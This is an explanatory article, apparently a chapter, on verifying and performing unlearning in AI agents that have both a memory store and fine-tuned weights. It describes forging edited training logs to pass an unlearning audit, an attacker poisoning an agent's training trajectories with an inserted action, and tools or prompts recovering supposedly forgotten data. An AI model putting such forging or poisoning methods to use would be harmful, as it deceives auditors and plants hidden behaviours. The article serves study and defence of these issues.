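Even an auditor who could inspect every weight couldn't establish which data the company had used. Thudi and colleagues base their argument for this on how each training step averages the changes that the cases in a batch would make. Two cases that would move a weight by 2 and 4 units average to 3, and so do two others that would move it by 1 and 5. So a batch that contains case 212 may have nearly the same effect as one that doesn't.

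Thudi and colleagues use the term "forging" for deliberately exploiting this fact. Suppose the shop has a log of the batches and weights at every step, and wants to avoid retraining. It searches for substitutes for the six batches that contain case 212, and edits the log to show them instead. An auditor can re-run any step and compare the result with the recorded weights, but has to accept small differences because computers round numbers differently. If the substitutes produce weights close enough to the recorded ones, the edited log passes, so the same weights have one valid log with case 212 and another without it.

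"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" proves that if the training batches are large enough and the data come from the same source, a batch containing the deleted data almost certainly has a close substitute, meaning a batch without that data that changes the weights in nearly the same way. The paper concludes that neither the final weights nor the sequence of saved weights can prove unlearning. A company can prove only that it ran a suitable procedure under outside scrutiny.

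Forgery is less of a threat in practice than readers might infer from the proof. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the results of repeated training steps differ because of hardware and software. Existing forgeries produced errors often several orders of magnitude larger than this variation, so an auditor who sets a strict threshold would catch them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) also concludes that forgeries are difficult and detectable.

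Detecting these forgeries requires the training log, so an auditor who has only the final weights still can't detect them. Suliman and colleagues suspect that perfect forgeries may be infeasible to compute even for simple models, but they have not proved it.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes that the company produce a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an auditor check that the company carried out the procedure correctly without seeing the private data. The design includes defences against two known kinds of forging. Like a deletion receipt, the proof covers a specific operation and can't show that the company has destroyed every copy of the old model.

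### Memory and weights compared

The table compares a single record in an agent's memory store with a single example in a model's training data.

| Question | Stored memory | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone locate the item? | Yes, by record number, or less reliably by search | Only in the training data. In the weights, its effect mixes with that of other examples |
| Can anyone inspect its absence? | Yes, in every store, file and backup the operator knows about | Not in the weights, but an auditor can inspect the training data and log |
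| Can anyone trace its derivatives? | Yes, if the system recorded provenance when it wrote each memory | Not within one model. SISA confines the effect to one shard's model |
| What is the reference for success? | A twin agent that never held the record | A model retrained without the example |
| What does a check cost? | Milliseconds for a look-up, but often hundreds of runs and a twin for a test of behaviour | Several retraining runs to validate the test, then 0.03 to 0.22 seconds per record in Gulati and Wunder's small models |
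| What doubt remains? | Missing links, unknown copies, and other records that imply the same information | Untried ways to recover the data, an unsuitable comparison group, and whether the company really followed the procedure |

Deletion from memory can be confirmed only with complete provenance and a full list of copies, and many of the systems described earlier have neither. Without them, the shop has to rely on behavioural tests, as it would for a trained model.

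Retraining can also give a strong guarantee of deletion for weights. If the shop goes back to the original model and fine-tunes it only on data that case 212 never influenced, the new weights can't contain anything the model learned from that case during fine-tuning. The same reasoning applies to a memory rebuilt from records outside the closure. The shop discards the old weights, so nobody has to find the case's influence in them.

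The guarantee depends on how thoroughly the dataset was cleaned. If the shop removes case 212 but keeps cases 305 and 318, which repeat the mistake, the retrained model can learn the same habit from them. Someone has to trace the derived examples in the training data, just as they would in a memory store.

With good provenance, the shop can withdraw six records from memory and leave the others alone. To get an equally strong guarantee for the weights, it has to repeat the fine-tuning, or at least the part that a scheme such as SISA has isolated. A shop that fine-tunes a small model on 1,000 cases can reasonably do this and skip approximate unlearning. If the unwanted information was already in the original model, only the company that trained that model could retrain it, so the shop would have to rely on tests of the model's behaviour.

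## When memory and weights both carry the experience

A shop that fine-tunes its model on stored cases will usually keep those cases in the memory store too. Case 212 then affects the agent through the prompt whenever a search retrieves it, and through the weights on every request. If the shop deletes the case from only the memory store or only the weights, the agent can recover it from the other.

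### How an experience gets into both

Training on past work can carry a harmful record into the weights because the record looks like a success. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (Shi and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a household agent trained on a record of putting an alarm clock on a desk. An attacker has added an unrelated step in which the agent runs a microwave. The clock still ends up on the desk, so training rewards the whole sequence, including the added step. The agent may then run the microwave during a different task, such as carrying an egg to a desk. Case 212 could enter a training set in the same way, because it is also labeled "success".

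The model's weights may also have contained the content before the agent stored it. If a customer is a public figure whose address appeared in the model's original training data, deleting the address from memory leaves it in the weights.

Training on stored cases also undermines the guarantee provenance gives. Ameur and colleagues prove that records outside a closure are independent of the deleted source, but their proof assumes that the model's weights don't depend on that source. This assumption fails once the shop fine-tunes its model on case 212. Everything the new model writes then depends on case 212 to some degree, even if no link in the provenance graph leads back to it. If the new model has added 400 records, all 400 belong in the closure on a strict reading. For a bad refund, the shop could reasonably review only the refund cases among them. To find these, it needs to store the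 model's version number with each record and keep a list of the cases it used to train each version.

### How deleted content returns

*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "backflow" for the return of deleted content from memory to weights or from weights to memory. If a developer removes a fact from the weights but leaves it in memory, the agent can retrieve it into the prompt, and the next training run may then restore it to the weights.

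Content can also flow from the weights to memory. Suppose the shop deletes the closure of case 212 but keeps the fine-tuned model. The model later pays another late refund without checking the date, the evaluator marks this as a success, and the agent saves it as a new case. The new record has no provenance link to case 212, and a write filter would also miss it.

### Adding memory to unlearned models

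In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (October 2026), Lin, Xu and colleagues tested whether unlearning in the weights still works once the model is part of an agent. They used TOFU's 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each. The model was meant to forget ten of the authors and retain what it knew about the other 190.

The researchers applied three unlearning methods, NPO, GradDiff (GD in the table) and KL minimisation (KL), to two models. KL minimisation uses gradient ascent on the targeted answers while keeping predictions about the retained authors close to the original model's. The researchers ran each unlearned model alone, with memories supplied by Mem0, with a search tool for a fixed set of local web pages, and with both. The table gives scores for targeted authors first, then retained authors. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

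| Model | Method | Weights only | With memory | With web search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 49.8 / 50.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GD | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
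| Qwen3-8B | None | 43.6 / 43.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | GD | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

On Llama, NPO cut the score for targeted authors from 49.8 to 27.0, but it also cut the score for retained authors from 50.2 to 34.4, which means much of the drop was general damage. Adding memory raised Qwen's average score for targeted authors from 19.9 to 26.5, while Llama's hardly changed, from 39.5 to 40.9. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning had removed.

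That conclusion is uncertain because the researchers describe the memory in conflicting ways. They write that they built the memory and the web pages from the same author profiles, and that the pages cover all 200 authors. But in a figure caption, they state that neither source held any record of the target. The scores fit the caption better. Memory raised Qwen's average by about 26 points for retained authors but only 7 for targeted ones. If the memory had covered both groups, the two increases should have been closer. If the caption is right, the 7 points may have come from wording in other authors' records, or from retrieved text that helped the model recall something left in its weights. The researchers also never deleted anything from the memory, so the results don't show how much cleaning it would have helped.

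Web search lowered the average score for targeted authors from 29.7 to 12.9 and for retained authors from 34.9 to 17.3. The retained authors' average fell because the agents used the tool badly, so the drop for targeted authors is not good evidence of better forgetting. Qwen gave empty answers to between 24% and 58% of the questions. When the researchers asked one agent about the early life of an invented author called Raven Marais, it described another author's childhood in Harare.

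A method's score on the model alone didn't predict its score in the full agent. On Qwen, KL had the lowest score for targeted authors without memory or tools and the highest with both. That agent called the search tool for only 0.5% of the targeted questions, so the web pages can't be why it scored higher than with memory alone. Describing the tool in the prompt may have changed how the model answered.

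### Fetching the content again with tools

Agents that use tools well can recover a lot of unlearned material. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the unlearning method NPO to suppress facts about public figures in Qwen-3-4B. The model's score on those facts fell from 57.7 to 44.6. With tools such as web search, the unlearned model scored 68.6, close to the original model's 74.6 with tools. In a test on copyrighted books, unlearning lowered the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it to 29.8.

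The researchers then added a second stage of training, in which the model practises with simulated tools. A language-model judge gives it +1 for a response that reveals nothing, −0.5 for a suspicious search that exposes no answer, and −2 for revealing the answer. On questions about other subjects, the model earns rewards for correct answers and sensible tool use, so that it doesn't learn to avoid tools altogether. The second stage lowered the score on the targeted facts from 68.6 to 47.5, but it also lowered the score on related facts that the model should have kept, from 60.6 to 55.8.

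Such training only teaches a model not to look for information that is still available. Even after the experiences are removed from its memory and weights, the shop's agent could still find the $480 payment in the order system and treat it as a precedent, or find a deleted address in old emails. Because the shop controls most of its agent's sources, it can do better than such training by erasing the address from the emails and blocking the agent's access to payment records the shop must keep.

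### Synchronized Backflow Unlearning

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), which cleans first the memory and then the weights. To clean the memory, SBU adds the targeted records to a blocklist so that searches skip them immediately, then follows provenance links to everything derived from them. It removes derived records that have no other source and marks affected reflections as outdated. It then deletes the targeted records and their embeddings, but rebuilds the search index only when the blocklist has more than 100 entries.

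SBU then trains the weights on a mixture of targeted and retained examples, minimising

L = CE(retained) + λT² · KL(p ‖ p₀), with the second term averaged over the targeted examples.

CE is the ordinary training loss. KL measures how far the model's word probabilities *p* are from *p*₀, the probabilities given by a model with random weights. The setting λ controls how strongly the model forgets, and *T* smooths both sets of probabilities. A random model gives all words nearly equal probability, so the training makes the real model unsure about the targeted material instead of confidently wrong. Wang and colleagues clean the memory first so that the model can't relearn the deleted content from retrieved records while its weights are changing.

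SBU doesn't meet the researchers' own definition of deletion, which requires removing every record derived from the target. It keeps derived records that also have other sources, such as the summary S, even if they repeat an address from the deleted record.

Wang and colleagues tested SBU on a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. The table shows the results on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, when they targeted 100 questions. The last column is the AUC of a membership test, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

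| What the researchers cleaned | Correct on targeted questions | Correct on test questions | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Both (SBU) | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both the memory and the weights gave the best membership result. The researchers call this a 24.8% improvement in privacy, but they calculate that figure against another unlearning method that did slightly worse than the original model.

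The drop to 73.0% on the targeted questions is harder to interpret. A model that had never trained on those 100 questions would probably still answer about 90% of them correctly from general medical knowledge, as it does on the test questions. SBU therefore seems to have made the model worse at these questions than if it had never seen them.

It is also unclear how much each half of SBU contributes. On MedQA, cleaning the weights accounted for most of the drop. On MedMCQA, another set of exam questions, rebuilding the memory from retained records without changing the weights gave 72.0% accuracy on the targeted questions, almost the same as SBU's 71.3%. The claim that weights can restore deleted memories rests on a single case study, so how often this happens is unknown.

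### Forgetting a sequence of actions

An operator who rents a model usually can't change its weights. *Secure Forgetting* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this situation. The operator deletes the relevant memory entries, and a small language model turns the deletion request into an instruction that the agent reads from then on. The instruction can tell the agent to avoid one location or item, to avoid a particular sequence of steps, or to act as if it had never seen a whole environment. Ye and colleagues add the instruction because an agent that only loses the entries may acquire them again.

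In a simulated household, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini avoided every forgotten sequence within five attempts, and its success rate on tasks fell only from 91% to 88%. The researchers also tested whether an outsider could discover what an agent had forgotten by giving it tasks whose best route passed through the forgotten location. In a grid world, the agent visited that location in 99% of runs before the deletion and 2% afterwards. An agent that had never seen the location visited it in 1% of runs, but the researchers had left the location out of that agent's instructions, and an agent free to explore might have found it.

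The method is poorly suited to private data because the instruction can name the thing to be forgotten. One instruction, for example, tells the agent to remove "cabinet 6" from a list. An instruction to avoid a customer's address would put that address in the agent's prompt. The outsider in these tests only watched the agent's behavior, whereas Yao and colleagues got agents to reveal forgotten information by asking what they had been told to forget.

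Shi and Wang object that a model with unchanged weights can still reproduce the unwanted actions. Their method, GiRPO, uses reinforcement learning to change the weights. The model attempts a task several times, and the software adds the unwanted sequence to these attempts as if the model had produced it. If the real attempts all score 10, the unwanted one might get 9.9. Training then makes that sequence less likely, and a cap on the penalty protects the model's other abilities.

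In a test on 650 household cleaning tasks, the original model completed 91.5% of the tasks and repeated the targeted sequence exactly in 33.9% of attempts. NPO reduced exact repeats to 0.5%, but it also reduced the success rate to 1.2%. GiRPO reduced exact repeats to 1.4% and lowered the success rate only to 88.4%. When the targets were 100 tasks of mixed types, NPO lowered the success rate much less, from 82.0% to 75.1%.

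Exact repetition is a weak test of forgetting because an agent can pass it by changing one harmless step. For example, an agent would count as having forgotten case 212 if it paid a late refund without checking the date but looked up the customer's name first. A language model rated GiRPO's new sequences as still 60.5% similar to the targeted ones, down from 83.0%.

### Finding out where an answer comes from

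Before changing the weights, an operator needs to know whether they contribute to the problem. Raeesi and Roed separated the contributions of memory and weights in a limited memory language model, a type of model introduced in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026). Training leaves factual values out of the loss, so the model learns to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them.

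Raeesi and Roed asked the same questions with the database intact, with a fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and retrieval switched off. If the model still gives the deleted answer with retrieval off, the answer must come from the weights. If it gives the answer only with retrieval on, the remaining records helped it. Across 12,228 deletions, the weights alone produced the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. With retrieval on, the total rate ranged from 0.7% to 13.6%, depending on the database.

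The highest rate, 13.6%, came from databases that also stated the deleted fact in other words. After the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, for example, the model could still find an entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the government's seat. The model had answered only about 33% of the questions in those databases correctly before the deletion, so roughly two in five of its correct answers survived. The software returned the closest record even when nothing matched well, which probably made such recoveries more common.

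The near-zero result comes from one small model designed to keep facts out of its weights. A fine-tuned support agent could give a very different result. Testing with retrieval off can miss knowledge that the model recalls only when a related memory is in its prompt, so the operator also needs to test with retrieval on.

The shop can run the same test on late refund requests. It should also test the model from before the fine-tuning as a control, since an agent without memory may make mistakes simply because it has no guidance. The figures below are invented.

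| Model | Memory | Improper refunds paid |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Complete, including case 212 | 90% |
| Fine-tuned | Closure of case 212 deleted | 45% |
| Fine-tuned | Switched off | 40% |
| Original | Switched off | 10% |

In this example, cleaning the memory halved the problem, and most of what remains comes from the fine-tuning. The test doesn't show that case 212 caused the remaining problem, since the model may have learned the same habit from other training cases. To find out, the shop would have to retrain the model without the closure.

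### The order of work for an operator

The shop should first halt any training run that uses the affected cases and remove the whole closure from the next training set, including copies engineers have already exported. Until the shop has dealt with the weights, someone should review new refund cases before the agent saves them, because the current model may keep making the same mistake.

The next step is to clean the memory, which takes much less time than training and immediately removes one source of the problem. Any retraining will also need to draw its data from the cleaned store.

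Once the memory is clean, the shop can test whether the weights also need fixing. If the fine-tuned model handles late refunds as well as the original, the shop can leave the weights alone. This test isn't enough for private data, because a model can retain an address without revealing it in a test.

If the weights do need repair, the quickest remedy is to restore a version of the model saved before it trained on any of the affected cases. The shop loses what the model has learned since then, but can recover most of it by retraining that version on the cleaned cases. Approximate unlearning makes sense mainly when no clean version exists, for instance because the content was in the original model's training data. After either repair, the shop should test the complete agent, with its memory and tools, before putting it back to work.

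After replacing the model, the shop still has to check the records that the affected version wrote while in service. Otherwise the new model will retrieve them as examples, and they may be used in the next training run.
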